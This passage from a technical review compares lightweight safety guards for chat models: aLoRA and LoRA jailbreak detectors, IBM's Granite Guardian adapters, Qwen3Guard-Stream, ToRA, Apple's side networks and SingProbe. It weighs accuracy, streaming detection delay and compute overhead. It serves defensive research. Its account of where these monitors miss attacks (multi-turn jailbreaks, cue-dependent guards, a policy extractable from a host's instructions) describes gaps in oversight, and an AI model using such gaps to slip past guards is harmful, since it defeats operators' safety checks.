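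The limit may not matter much for a guard, since LoRA-Guard's output head did nearly as well on BeaverTails without adapters as with them. Harms that the host tends to miss could be harder to detect.

### Accuracy on jailbreaks and other tasks

The most relevant accuracy test compares two jailbreak detectors for Granite 3.2 8B Instruct, an IBM chat model. Greenewald and colleagues trained one with aLoRA and one with ordinary LoRA, both at rank 32, on the same 40,000 harmful and benign prompts. They focused on jailbreaks that rely on social manipulation and tested both detectors on 3,282 prompts from datasets not used in training.

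| Jailbreak detector | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| aLoRA | 92.5% | 86.3% | 1.3% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 94.3% | 89.8% | 1.1% |

Out of 1,000 jailbreak prompts, the aLoRA detector would miss 137 and the ordinary one 102. That is about a third more missed attacks for aLoRA, although Greenewald and colleagues describe the difference between the detectors as very small. The reported rates imply that about half of the test prompts were jailbreaks, and with that many examples, a gap of 3.5 points in recall is unlikely to come from the choice of test prompts alone. It could still come from the training run, since the comparison covers only one detector of each kind. Both detectors had the same rank, so the test doesn't show whether a higher rank would have closed the gap.

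The low false positive rates are less impressive because the benign test prompts come from Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions, and most of them probably look nothing like an attack. Safe requests that resemble unsafe ones, like those in XSTest, would be a harder test. The detectors also judge only a single prompt, so the results do not cover attacks spread over several messages. IBM released its jailbreak adapter for this host (described in the *Granite 3.2 8B Instruct* model card) as an experiment, without guaranteed performance or support.

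Greenewald and colleagues also compared the two methods on seven other tasks with four host models, choosing the rank and learning rate for each by search. The median difference in accuracy was zero, and the mean was 0.6 points in favour of ordinary LoRA. The difference was not statistically significant, but individual results varied so much that the test could easily have missed a real one. On rewriting Hindi sentences with Llama 3.1 8B, for example, ordinary LoRA scored 86.1% and aLoRA scored 35.2%. Some test sets were also tiny, with 11 questions in the smallest.

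The results look better for aLoRA when the task is to choose from a short list of answers, as most guards do. On the four tasks of that type, aLoRA was 3.1 points ahead on average. On one of them, sorting hateful Bengali posts by topic, it did better with all four hosts, by 2.6 to 15 points. On the three tasks with free-form answers, ordinary LoRA was ahead by about 5 points on average, mostly because of the Hindi task. Li and colleagues likewise describe aLoRA as slightly weaker on complex tasks with longer outputs. A guard that writes an explanation may therefore lose more accuracy than one that only gives a label.

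In another yes-or-no test, the adapters judged whether a set of documents contained the answer to a user's question. The average F1 over the two classes, weighted by class size, was 82.2 for aLoRA and 77.4 for ordinary LoRA on one dataset, and 86.2 and 86.1 on another. The aLoRA adapter had to judge text that the host's unmodified weights had processed, much as a guard does, and activating it late did not lower F1 on either dataset.

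### IBM's Granite Guardian adapters

IBM now offers guards of this type as a product. IBM Research's *Building AI more like software* announced three libraries of adapters for its Granite 4.1 models, including a Guardian Library for checking safety, facts and policy "without a separate guardrail model". The library has four adapters:

- Guardian Core judges a prompt or response against a criterion chosen for each call, such as harm, jailbreaking, violence or social bias. It answers yes or no, and IBM's software turns the answer into a score between 0 and 1.
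- Policy Guardrails compares a situation with a written policy and answers that it is compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous.
- Factuality Detection looks for conflicts between a response and the source texts supplied with it.
- Factuality Correction rewrites a response to fix errors of fact.

Only the first two resemble the guards that screen chatbots for harm. An operator who wants Guardian Core to check for five kinds of harm can call it five times on the same conversation, and with aLoRA all five calls can use the host's cache.

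IBM's descriptions differ on whether these adapters are LoRA or activated LoRA (aLoRA). The *Granite Guardian Library* card describes all four as LoRA adapters for Granite 4.0 Micro, a small model from the previous generation. The May 2026 card for *granite switch 4.1 8b preview*, a version of Granite 4.1 8B with 12 built-in adapters, describes the same four as aLoRA. A public demo of that model, *Granite Switch 4.1 8B*, runs Guardian Core on finished answers and displays how much of the cache it reused.

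Operators can also assemble a model themselves with IBM's Granite Switch tool. According to the *Granite Switch* documentation, the tool prefers the aLoRA version of an adapter but also accepts ordinary LoRA. Operators should check which version of a guard the assembled model contains, because an ordinary LoRA guard needs the second prefill that aLoRA avoids.

Granite Switch adds a layer to the host that detects control tokens in the input. Each control token stands for one adapter, which the layer activates in the rest of the network from that position onward. Each adapter uses the host's cache and never another adapter's, so developers can train, test and replace the adapters separately.

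IBM's announcement and the two model cards give no accuracy figures for the four Guardian adapters. IBM keeps its benchmark comparisons in a separate online catalogue. The only accuracy result in the announcement is for another library's adapter, one that checks whether a response follows the user's instructions. The 3B version of Granite 4.1 reached a balanced accuracy of 84% with this adapter, compared with 51% when IBM gave the same model the task in an ordinary prompt. This is a large improvement on a related task, but it doesn't show how well Guardian Core detects harm. IBM also warns that the Guardian adapters don't replace safety tests of the complete application.

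### Checking a conversation against a written policy

Guardian Core and Policy Guardrails, like Llama Guard and Roblox Guard 1.0, let an operator change the rules without retraining. The standalone Granite Guardian also accepts custom criteria. In an example from IBM, the criterion is that a user's message contains personal information, and the guard flags a message with a social security number. IBM says custom criteria need testing before use, which is sensible because a guard may follow an unfamiliar rule less reliably than the ones it learned in training.

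With aLoRA, the policy's position in the input affects how much the guard has to compute. Llama Guard puts its policy before the conversation. Adding text at the start would make the host's cache useless, so an aLoRA guard can use that order only if the host's input also began with the policy. Otherwise, the policy has to come after the conversation, where IBM's implementation allows extra text following the invocation sequence.

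The guard must then process the policy again for every conversation. With a 500-token policy and a four-token invocation sequence, a check on the rug conversation would involve 664 tokens, of which the cache would cover only 160, or 24%. For a 10,000-token conversation, the cache would cover 95%. A standalone guard with its policy at the start can store the policy's keys and values once and reuse them for every user, but it must still process each conversation. Late activation therefore saves the most computation when conversations are long and policies are short.

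An operator could put the policy in the host's own instructions, so that both the host and the guard can use the cached version. But that might change how the host answers, and users could try to trick the host into revealing the policy.

Policy Guardrails has a third answer, "ambiguous", for cases where the adapter can't decide with high certainty. This is useful if a person can review those cases, but a chatbot that has to reply within a second or two needs a fixed rule for them. Blocking every ambiguous case raises both recall and the false positive rate, while allowing them all lowers both. A score that leaves out the ambiguous cases would make the guard look better than it is, because those are probably the hardest to classify.

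## Running the guard beside generation, token by token

Most chatbots display an answer while the host is still generating it, so a guard that checks only the finished response may label it "unsafe" after the user has read it. The operator could hold the text back until the check is over, but the user would then see nothing while the host generated the whole answer, which takes half a minute for 900 tokens at 30 tokens per second.

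Streaming detection scores the response as it grows, so the system can stop the host partway. The simplest method is to call an ordinary guard repeatedly. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, simulated this by sending a standalone guard the whole response so far after every 32 tokens. A 1,024-token response then requires 32 passes over a total of 16,896 tokens, more than 16 times its length. Keeping the guard's cache between calls could avoid most of this work, but the host could still generate up to 31 more tokens after a harmful one before the next check.

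### Qwen3Guard-Stream

Zhao and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, built Qwen3Guard-Stream for this purpose. It is a standalone guard made from a Qwen3 language model, with 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters. One output head labels the user's prompt at its last token. Another labels the response at every token as safe, controversial or unsafe, and gives a harm category. The guard receives each token as soon as the host produces it and processes it only once. To avoid false alarms from a single odd token, it flags a response only when it labels two tokens in a row as unsafe or controversial.

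Training such a guard requires labels that show where the harm begins, but safety datasets usually have one label for a whole response. Zhao and colleagues found the starting points automatically. They cut each unsafe response off after every token and had several language models continue it. If at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, the token became a candidate for the starting point. This test alone could flag a harmless opening, because language models may continue it harmfully. So a larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, also judged the cut-off text without guessing what would follow. Zhao and colleagues took the first token that failed both tests as the starting point and gave it and all later tokens the response's label.

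Guards are somewhat less accurate when they judge a partial response. On English responses, the 4-billion-parameter streaming guard had an average F1 of 81.8, compared with 83.7 for the version that reads the finished response. Zhao and colleagues also tested the timing on 813 unsafe responses in which people had marked the first unsafe sentence, because annotators rarely agreed on an exact token. The guard's first flag fell in the marked sentence in nearly 86% of cases. Reasoning text, the working that some models write before an answer, was harder. On 569 responses that included it, the guard caught the harm within 128 tokens about 67% of the time. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) notes that larger versions did worse on reasoning text, with the 0.6B detecting harm in time most often, followed by the 4B and then the 8B.

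After the guard flags a response, the host can try again instead of ending the conversation. Zhao and colleagues combined the 4B guard with CARE, which goes back to an earlier point in the text and has the host retry up to five times. With a 4-billion-parameter host and no reasoning text, the share of responses that a larger Qwen model classified as safe rose from 47.5% to 85.7%. The retries made users wait for about 70 extra tokens on average.

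Qwen3Guard-Stream is a second model that has to run at every token, which nearly doubles the time per token when the host and the guard are the same size and share one graphics card. *Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) proposes a guard that avoids most of this slowdown by using arithmetic units that sit idle while the host decodes.

### Idle arithmetic during decoding

ToRA (Tandem of low-Rank Adapters) is designed for assistants that run on a user's own machine and answer one person at a time. The host model in the test was Qwen3-0.6B, running on an RTX A6000 graphics card. Its weights take up about 1.19 GB, and its cache adds roughly 0.24 GB after 2,000 tokens. The card has to read nearly all of this from memory for every new token. NVIDIA (2022) lists the card's memory bandwidth as 768 GB per second, so reading the data takes at least 1.9 milliseconds. The measured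 time was 3.0 milliseconds per token.

The arithmetic takes far less time than reading from memory. Each two-byte weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, which is one operation per byte. An A6000 can do about 202 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, according to *WaveFront Decoding* (2026), so decoding for one user needs about 0.5% of the card's arithmetic capacity. If a second calculation used the same weights and the same cache while they were on the chip, the card would do two operations per byte and still spend nearly all its time waiting for memory. *LIMINAL* (2025), which models decoding on several chip designs, likewise estimates that small batches use 1% or less of arithmetic capacity.

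The same bottleneck exists on other local hardware, though the amount of spare arithmetic varies. Apple reports that on its laptops, memory bandwidth limits every token after the first. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) estimates that a desktop or server CPU can do about 20 operations per byte, and that decoding uses 4 of them if each weight is compressed to half a byte. A guard could use another 4 and still fit, but the CPU has room for only five such calculations in total, including decoding, compared with about 50 on the A6000.

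On very fast chips, memory bandwidth explains less of the delay. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured decoding for a single user on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. NVIDIA's L4, a relatively slow card, reached about 81% of its peak bandwidth, but the much faster H100 reached only 27%. Something other than fetching data from memory takes up most of the time on the H100, so results from an A6000 may not carry over to it.

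### One decoding step for the host and the guard

Qwen3-0.6B has 28 layers, each with an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. ToRA runs the first 14 layers and the attention block of the fifteenth once, then splits the calculation into two paths. The host's path continues through the original weights and produces the next token. The guard's path goes through the same upper layers, but with rank-8 LoRA adapters on the three matrices of each feed-forward block. On this path, a classification head replaces the language head and gives two scores, one for harm in the prompt and one for harm in the response. The guard has 2.43 million trained parameters, about 1.05 million of them in the classification head.

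From the sixteenth layer onward, each path also needs its own attention, because their inputs now differ. ToRA leaves the attention weights unadapted. For the current token t, the guard computes

o_t = softmax(q_t · [K_host ; k_t] / √d) [V_host ; v_t]

Here q_t, k_t and v_t are the guard's own query, key and value for the current token. K_host and V_host are the keys and values the host has stored for all earlier tokens. The semicolon means that the guard's entry is added at the end. The guard discards k_t and v_t after the calculation, so the host never uses them and the cache contains only the host's entries.

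Suppose the host is processing the 80th token of its answer about the wool rug. The cache holds 91 entries, 12 for the question and 79 for the answer. In each upper layer, the guard compares its query with those 91 keys and its own key. At the 81st token, the cache holds 92 entries, all computed by the host. The guard's score there depends only on the current token and the host's cache, not on anything the guard computed at the 80th token. In effect, the guard scores the conversation afresh at every token, whereas an Activated LoRA guard does so only where the software adds an invocation sequence.

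Zibakhsh and colleagues found that a guard reading the host's keys and values was about as accurate as one computing its own. They trained both guards with adapters in all 28 layers. The guard that shared the host's cache had an F1 of 81.4 on responses and 86.7 on prompts, compared with 81.2 and 86.5 for the guard with a separate cache. The separate cache added 9% to 59% to the memory traffic per token, while the shared one added less than 0.6%. These guards judged only complete responses, so the test doesn't show whether a separate cache would help detect harm earlier.

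### Kernels that read each weight once

Sharing weights saves time only if the graphics card fetches them once for both paths. Whether it does depends on the kernels, the small programs that run each operation on the card. Running the host and then the guard with standard kernels fetches the shared weights twice, which added about 51% to the time per token at this model size. Merging the adapters into a second copy of the weights also doubles the fetching in the layers that have adapters, and it takes up more memory.

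A standard library can instead multiply both paths' vectors by W in one operation, as if they belonged to two users. That fetches W once, but the adapter's small multiplications still run as separate operations. This approach added 15% to 21%.

Zibakhsh and colleagues wrote kernels that combine all of these steps. A kernel loads a small tile of W and multiplies it by the host's vector x₀ and the guard's vector x₁, keeping a separate running total for each. In the same loop, it calculates Ax₁. After the last tile, it adds the adapter's contribution to the guard's total only:

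host: y₀ = Wx₀

guard: y₁ = Wx₁ + sB(Ax₁)

The constant s sets the strength of the adapter. Fetching A and B adds only about 1% to the traffic for W. The kernels also merge operations that normally run one after another, so a feed-forward block needs two kernel launches in total for both paths, while the standard library needs four for the host alone.

The complete system is less than 1% slower than a host that uses the standard library. That figure slightly understates the guard's overhead, because the new kernels also speed up the host by 2.0% to 2.9%, and an operator could use them without a guard. Against a host with the same kernels, ToRA adds 4.0% at 512 tokens of context, 3.5% at 2,000 and 2.8% at 8,000. The added time stays at about 0.11 milliseconds per token, so the percentage falls as the host slows down with longer context.

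The guard should also leave the host's answer unchanged. Running them together can alter it, because a graphics card may add numbers in a different order when it handles two vectors instead of one, and the order affects rounding. A tiny difference in a score can change which token the host picks. To prevent this, the team chose each kernel's settings for two vectors and kept them when the guard was off. With every kernel setting they tested, the host's results were then bit-for-bit identical with and without the guard. The whole model's outputs also matched exactly without compilation, a step that makes the program faster. With compilation, which the speed tests used, the outputs differed by no more than the rounding that compilation itself causes. LoRA-Guard gives a firmer guarantee because it runs chat and guard at different times.

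### Labels for the middle of a response

Zibakhsh and colleagues trained the guard on existing conversations while the host stayed frozen. One pass through the host produces both the vectors at the point where the paths split and the keys and values for the upper layers, so the guard's path has to run only at labeled positions.

A guard trained with a label only at the end of each response learns to classify finished text. One guard trained this way had an F1 of about 81.5 on complete responses but detected only 19.9% of unsafe responses when used for streaming. A streaming guard raises a false alarm if its score exceeds the threshold at any point in a safe response. Training only on final tokens does nothing to keep earlier scores low, so the threshold probably had to be very high to limit false alarms.

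The team therefore added labels at 128 random positions in each training response. If the response is safe, all 128 positions are labeled safe. If it is unsafe, a teacher model marks where the harm begins, and positions before that point are labeled safe and the rest unsafe. For example, if a response has 300 tokens and the harm begins at the 120th, about 51 of the positions would be labeled safe and 77 unsafe. Together, the 128 labels count as much in the loss as the single label at the end.

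With these labels, streaming detection rose from 19.9% to 83.5%, while F1 on complete responses barely changed. So a guard's F1 on finished text is a poor predictor of how well it works during generation.

The teacher is Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B, the guard that ToRA competes with. Using it takes much less compute than repeating the search for onsets with many continuations per token, but it may pass on the teacher's mistakes. The teacher found no onset in 11.6% of the unsafe training responses. In these responses, the team labelled all sampled positions safe and kept only the final token unsafe, which trains ToRA not to flag harm the teacher missed until the final token.

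ToRA still detected 85.0% of unsafe responses in a trial with one random seed and no onsets from the teacher, so the teacher does not explain the high detection rate. The median delay between the start of the harm and the flag was 25 tokens in that trial, compared with 5 in the final version. The teacher's labels made detection earlier, and the labels in the middle of the response seem to have made streaming detection possible.

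Other developers avoid marking where harm starts. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) argues that a single token has no stable safety label, because harm often depends on the surrounding text. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) presents StreamGuard, which forecasts whether harm is coming. *NExT-Guard* (2026) describes a streaming guard that needs no training of its own. *Kelp* (2025) describes a guard trained only on labels for whole responses and reports a higher F1 than Qwen3Guard-Stream in most comparisons, although F1 doesn't measure timing.

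### Results on Qwen3-0.6B

Zibakhsh and colleagues compared ToRA with the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream and with SingProbe, a small classifier from Ant Group that reads the host's internal states from three layers. For the streaming tests, they set each guard's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of 1,703 safe responses, or at most 1% in a stricter version. ToRA's figures are averages over three training runs.

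| | ToRA | Qwen3Guard-Stream | SingProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response F1, 8 test sets | 81.4 | 80.4 | 77.6 |
| Prompt F1, 9 test sets | 86.3 | 84.6 | 83.0 |
| Unsafe responses detected, 5% limit | 83.6% | 84.7% | 71.8% |
| First flag in the unsafe part, 5% limit | 75.6% | 77.1% | 61.5% |
| Median delay, 5% limit | 5 tokens | 7 tokens | 7 tokens |
| Unsafe responses detected, 1% limit | 59.5% | 61.0% | 48.5% |
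| Added time per token, 2,000-token context | 3.5% | 85.9% | 1.6% |
| Added memory, 8,000-token context | 9.3 MiB | 2,049 MiB | 6.3 MiB |

Generating a 500-token answer would take about 1.49 seconds with the host alone, 1.54 seconds with ToRA and 2.76 seconds with Qwen3Guard-Stream. Of the 813 unsafe responses in the Qwen team's timing test, ToRA would catch about 680 and Qwen3Guard-Stream about 689. ToRA flags harm slightly sooner, partly because it needs only one token above the threshold, while Qwen3Guard-Stream needs two in a row.

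ToRA's lead in response F1 comes from one test set, XSTest, where it scored 91.8 and Qwen3Guard-Stream scored 83.8. The two guards are level on average across the other seven sets. ToRA's largest gain on prompts, 10.8 points, was on the test set from *ExpGuard*, and its training data included that dataset's training split. The results support that ToRA matches a separate guard of the same size, but they're weak evidence that it is more accurate.

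The comparison was also unequal. The team used the published versions of both rivals because their training data was unavailable. ToRA was trained on the official training splits of 10 of the 17 test sets, and the team tuned ToRA's F1 thresholds on held-out data from two of those sources, while the rivals kept their published rules. Thresholds can't account for the whole difference, since ToRA also had a slightly higher average AUPRC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. Training data can't explain all of SingProbe's deficit either, since a probe that the team trained on ToRA's data did even worse than SingProbe.

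The 11.8-point gap in streaming detection between ToRA and SingProbe probably also overstates ToRA's advantage because ToRA exceeded the 5% false alarm limit on new data. On safe BeaverTails responses held out of training, ToRA flagged 8.3%, Qwen3Guard-Stream 8.6% and SingProbe 4.8%. With the stricter threshold, ToRA flagged 1.8% of them and detected 59.5% of unsafe responses. A straight line between ToRA's two results gives about 71% detection at SingProbe's false alarm rate, close to SingProbe's 71.8%. The actual curve usually lies above such a line, so ToRA probably still detects more, but by less than 11.8 points.

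Even at the intended limits, catching more unsafe responses would mean accepting more false alarms. If an assistant wrote 10,000 safe answers, a 5% false alarm rate would interrupt 500. Lowering the rate to 1% would reduce that to 100, but at that rate ToRA missed about 40% of the unsafe responses on the timing test.

### The benchmark that ToRA loses

SingProbe did better on SingStreamBench, a set of 210 responses from its own developers. Its AUC for complete responses was 98.6, compared with 94.5 for Qwen3Guard-Stream and 92.8 for ToRA.

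According to the *SingProbe Technical Report*, the benchmark tests whether a guard reacts to the response itself or to cues around it. Some samples pair a harmful question with a polite refusal, which the guard should not flag. Others put harmless background or a disclaimer before the harmful part, or combine one harmful question with several ordinary ones. In older datasets, harm usually begins near the start of the response, so a guard could score well by reacting to the question.

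Zibakhsh and colleagues point out that the model which marked the onsets in SingStreamBench was also one of several models that labelled SingProbe's training data. That could favour SingProbe, but the overlap was only partial. Three models had to agree on the original examples, and people checked the 210 samples. The onset labels also matter little for this AUC, which uses one label per response. The overlap can't explain why ToRA scored lower than Qwen3Guard-Stream, which came from a different company. ToRA may depend more on the wording of the question or have more trouble with mixed responses, but the team did not report results for each kind of sample.

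### Larger hosts and busier servers

The accuracy results cover one host with 0.6 billion parameters. A larger host may improve both methods. In tests by Ant Group's developers, SingProbe's average response F1 was 85.1 on the smaller of two hosts and 87.3 on the larger. ToRA's lead over a probe could therefore shrink on larger hosts, or grow if the adapters gain more than the probe does. Zibakhsh and colleagues also timed a 1.7-billion-parameter host, where ToRA with an untrained adapter added 2.8% to 3.3%. At 8 billion parameters, they tested only the feed-forward blocks.

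The saving over a standalone guard would also be smaller with a larger host. Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B adds about 2.55 milliseconds per token at 2,000 tokens of context, which is 85.9% of the time a host of the same size needs. An 8-billion-parameter host would need at least 21 milliseconds per token on the same card just to fetch its weights, so the same guard would add at most about 12%. The operator would still need 2 GB of extra memory for a long conversation.

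All of ToRA's speed tests used a single user, which leaves arithmetic units on the card idle. The guard's extra arithmetic takes almost no time because it can use those idle units, though it still uses energy, and the team did not measure how much. The team calculates that the guard adds 41% to the arithmetic at 4,000 tokens of context. Adapting all 28 layers would add 84% and raise detection by only one point, to 84.5%, so the team adapted half of them.

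On a server, many users share each fetch of the weights. If an A6000 decodes for 150 users at once, the feed-forward blocks do about 150 operations per byte, still below the 202 at which compute becomes the card's bottleneck. Adding ToRA for every user would double this to 300 in the upper layers, and the feed-forward blocks there would take about 50% longer. Attention would slow down less, because it stays memory-bound at any batch size, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* explains, and ToRA reads each user's cache once for both paths. The slowdown would therefore be worst with many users and short conversations. Serving many users at once would also require new kernels, since the current ones handle one host vector and one guard vector.

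SingProbe slows generation less because it does much less arithmetic. In its developers' tests on a larger host, it added less than 0.5% to the time between tokens with anywhere from 1 to 32 simultaneous requests.

Speculative decoding, a common way to speed up local assistants, uses the same idle computing capacity as the guard. A fast method drafts several tokens, and the host checks them in one pass. *SLIM* (2026) lists it among the techniques that increase how much computation a chip does per memory access. If the host checks five tokens at a time, ToRA needs five more calculations in the upper layers, for a total of ten. An A6000 has the capacity for ten, but a CPU with half-byte weights reaches its limit at five, so the guard would slow the host down.

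## Side networks and probes that read the host's internal states

ToRA still runs the guard's own vector through half of the host's layers. A guard needs less compute if it only reads the vectors that every host layer already produces for each token, without using the host's weights for its own calculations. A small separate network takes copies of these vectors and computes a safety score. The network is called a probe if it is just a small classifier, like SingProbe, and a side network if it has a stack of layers running alongside the host's. It sends nothing back to the host, so the host's answers stay the same, and the conversation passes through the host only once.

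The host computes its internal states to predict the next token, not to separate safe text from unsafe text, so a guard that only reads them might be less accurate than one that adapts the host's layers.

### Three designs from Apple

*Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (Krishna, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes three guards of this kind built at Apple. One of the hosts was Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers and represents each token as a vector of 3,584 numbers.

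The simplest guard is a logistic regression on the vector h from a single layer:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is a list of 3,584 trained weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the result into a probability. The team tried seven of the 28 layers and kept the best one for each task.

A larger design uses bottleneck layers. A small module beside every host layer takes in the host's vector, compresses it to 32 numbers, applies a non-linear function and expands the result. This guard can combine information from all depths of the host, but it processes each token separately, so it relies on the host to have already combined information from different parts of the text.

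The third design, the side network, is a shrunken copy of the host. It has the same kind of transformer layers, but its vectors are a sixteenth as wide and it has half as many attention heads. Each layer also receives the host's vector from the same depth. Because the side network has its own attention, it can compare tokens, and it needs a small separate cache when it runs during decoding. On Qwen2.5-7B it has about 25 million parameters.

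A side network with random weights would have to learn language from a few thousand safety examples. To avoid this, Krishna and colleagues first trained it to imitate the host's next-token predictions on up to 5 billion tokens of general text and then on 500,000 chat examples. This initial training took up to two days on eight A100 graphics cards. Training for a particular safety task took another two or three hours.

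For an input of 500 tokens, the logistic regression adds 0.00% to the host's arithmetic, the bottleneck layers 0.18% and the side network 0.77%. The side network's time overhead is larger, at about 5%. Processing 32 sequences of 1,000 tokens took 1.960 seconds with the host alone and 2.065 seconds with the side network. Krishna and colleagues did not optimise the code for speed, so a faster implementation may reduce this overhead. The test covered only the reading of complete inputs, and the overhead per generated token could be different.

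### The side network against a LoRA guard

The Apple team compared these guards with two "separate guardrails". The small one is a standalone model about the size of the side network, and it takes only the text as input. The full-size one is the host with a rank-32 LoRA adapter, essentially a LoRA guard that answers "Yes" or "No" after its own pass through the whole model. All the guards were trained on the same data, so the table directly compares adapting the host with reading its frozen states.

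The four tasks are detecting hate speech (the ToxiGen dataset), unsafe prompts (Aegis 2.0), unsafe responses (BeaverTails) and summaries that contradict their source document (SummEdits). The figures are AUCs.

| Task | Host | Small separate model | Logistic regression | Bottleneck layers | Side network | LoRA guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
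| | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| | Mistral-7B | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| | Gemma2-9B | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Unsafe prompts | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| | Mistral-7B | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| | Gemma2-9B | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Unsafe responses | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
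| | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| | Mistral-7B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| | Gemma2-9B | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| False summaries | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| | Mistral-7B | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| | Gemma2-9B | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.93 |

On the two Qwen hosts, the side network beats the LoRA guard in six of eight tests and ties in the other two. On Mistral and Gemma it loses all eight, mostly by 0.01. The largest loss is 0.04, on false summaries with Gemma.

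The side network's scores hardly change from host to host, so the pattern comes mostly from the LoRA guard, which does worse on Qwen. There is no obvious reason LoRA would suit a Qwen model less, and the training procedure may be responsible. Training was unstable on Mistral and Gemma, so the team ran every method three times on those hosts and kept the run that did best on validation data, but it apparently ran each method only once on Qwen. The highest learning rate the team tried was also a third of the one Elesedy and colleagues used for LoRA-Guard, and Alderete and colleagues found that LoRA can fall behind when its learning rate is too low. The LoRA guard could probably do better on Qwen than it does in the table.

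The LoRA guard had one advantage, an instruction at the start of its input that described the task. The side network received only the plain conversation, because adding an instruction would have changed the host's own calculation. The two approaches look about equal on the three harm-detection tasks, but the side network adds less than 1% to the arithmetic, while the LoRA guard adds 100%.

Krishna and colleagues report AUC up to 53% higher than that of standalone models of similar size. The 53% figure comes from detecting false summaries on Mistral, where the small standalone model scored 0.59, close to the 0.50 of random guessing. On unsafe prompts and responses, the side network beats the small model by only 0.03 or 0.04, so an operator who just wants to detect ordinary harmful content gains much less than 53%.

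The team also asked the host directly whether the conversation was harmful, adding the question at the end and reusing the host's cache, much like an Activated LoRA guard without the adapter. On BeaverTails with Qwen2.5-7B, the host's answers had an AUC of only 0.57, while the logistic regression on the same model's states reached 0.90, so the states can contain the information a guard needs even when the host's yes-or-no answers are nearly useless. When Elesedy and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B whether exchanges were harmful, its answers were similarly poor, flagging 99% of the unsafe exchanges and 99% of the safe ones.

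### Switching on a safer output path

A guard's usual response to an unsafe prompt is to block it. Krishna and colleagues instead used the verdict to change how the host answers. Their host for this experiment was Zephyr-7B, a chat model without safety training. Beside it they ran a second network, trained to prefer safe answers, which also reads the host's states and produces its own scores for the next token. The system picks the next token from

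softmax(λ z_host + (1 − λ) z_safe)

where z_host and z_safe are the two sets of scores. If the guard labels the prompt safe, λ is 1 and the host answers as usual. If the guard labels it unsafe, λ drops to 0 and the safety-trained network writes the answer.

The usual alternative is to train the whole model to be safer, which affects every answer. Doing this with LoRA lowered Zephyr's score on StrongREJECT, a test of how much help a model gives with harmful requests, from 0.58 to 0.04, but also lowered its score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, from 7.07 to 6.37. With the guard as a switch and a side network as the safe path, StrongREJECT fell to the same 0.04, while MT-Bench fell only to 6.89. Together, the two networks add less than 2% to the arithmetic.

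Another version of the safe path copies the host's last two layers and retrains only the copies. It adds about 6% to the computation because these layers are full-sized. The MT-Bench score stayed at 7.07, but the StrongREJECT score fell only to 0.11. The retrained layers cut the StrongREJECT score by 86% when used on every prompt, but by 81% when the guard decided when to use them. The guard probably missed some harmful prompts, which Zephyr then answered without protection. False alarms do less damage in this system than in one that blocks, since the user still gets an answer from the safer path.

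Krishna and colleagues used the retrained layers only to write text. A classifier could have the same structure, and ToRA comes close to it.

### SingProbe

The *SingProbe Technical Report* describes a probe from Ant Group that is more elaborate than a logistic regression. At each token, the probe joins the host's vectors from a shallow, a middle and a deep layer, and passes them through one attention block with its own queries, keys and values. The attention block lets the probe compare the current token with earlier ones, but it requires a small cache. Zibakhsh and colleagues measured 2.0 MiB of cache and 4.3 MiB of weights on Qwen3-0.6B with 8,000 tokens of context.

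SingProbe's final linear layer produces ten scores. Seven are for types of harmful request, one is for a safe request, one for harm in the response, and one for hallucination, meaning invented or unsupported claims. For the published results on prompts, the team let the host write up to 512 tokens of an answer and averaged the request scores over them, so those results don't measure how well SingProbe would screen a prompt before the host starts to answer.

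SingProbe learns from labels for whole responses. To avoid treating the harmless opening of an unsafe response as unsafe, it gives the tokens different weights in the loss:

weight of token t = softmax(β p_t / T)

Here p_t is the probe's current estimate that the response is unsafe at token t, the softmax runs over all tokens of the response, and T controls how much the weights differ. In an unsafe response, harmless opening tokens get low estimates, so they count for less. In a safe response, the tokens with the highest estimates are the most likely false alarms, and training focuses on lowering those estimates. The estimates are mostly noise at the start of training, so β begins near 0, which gives all tokens equal weight, and rises towards 1 as the estimates spread out.

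The basic idea of weighting tokens this way comes from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, a 2026 system that also monitors generation through the model's internal representations. Ant Group's developers reproduced its loss on their own host, with the same data and probe architecture as SingProbe. Average F1 on responses was 85.4 with equal weights, 86.5 with Anthropic's loss and 87.3 with SingProbe's. The AUC over individual tokens, which measures how well the probe locates harm within a response, was 92.3, 94.8 and 94.8 respectively. Most of the improvement in locating harm therefore comes from the weighting itself, and gradually increasing β adds almost nothing. Because these results come from a reproduction, they are only weak evidence of how well Anthropic's own system works.

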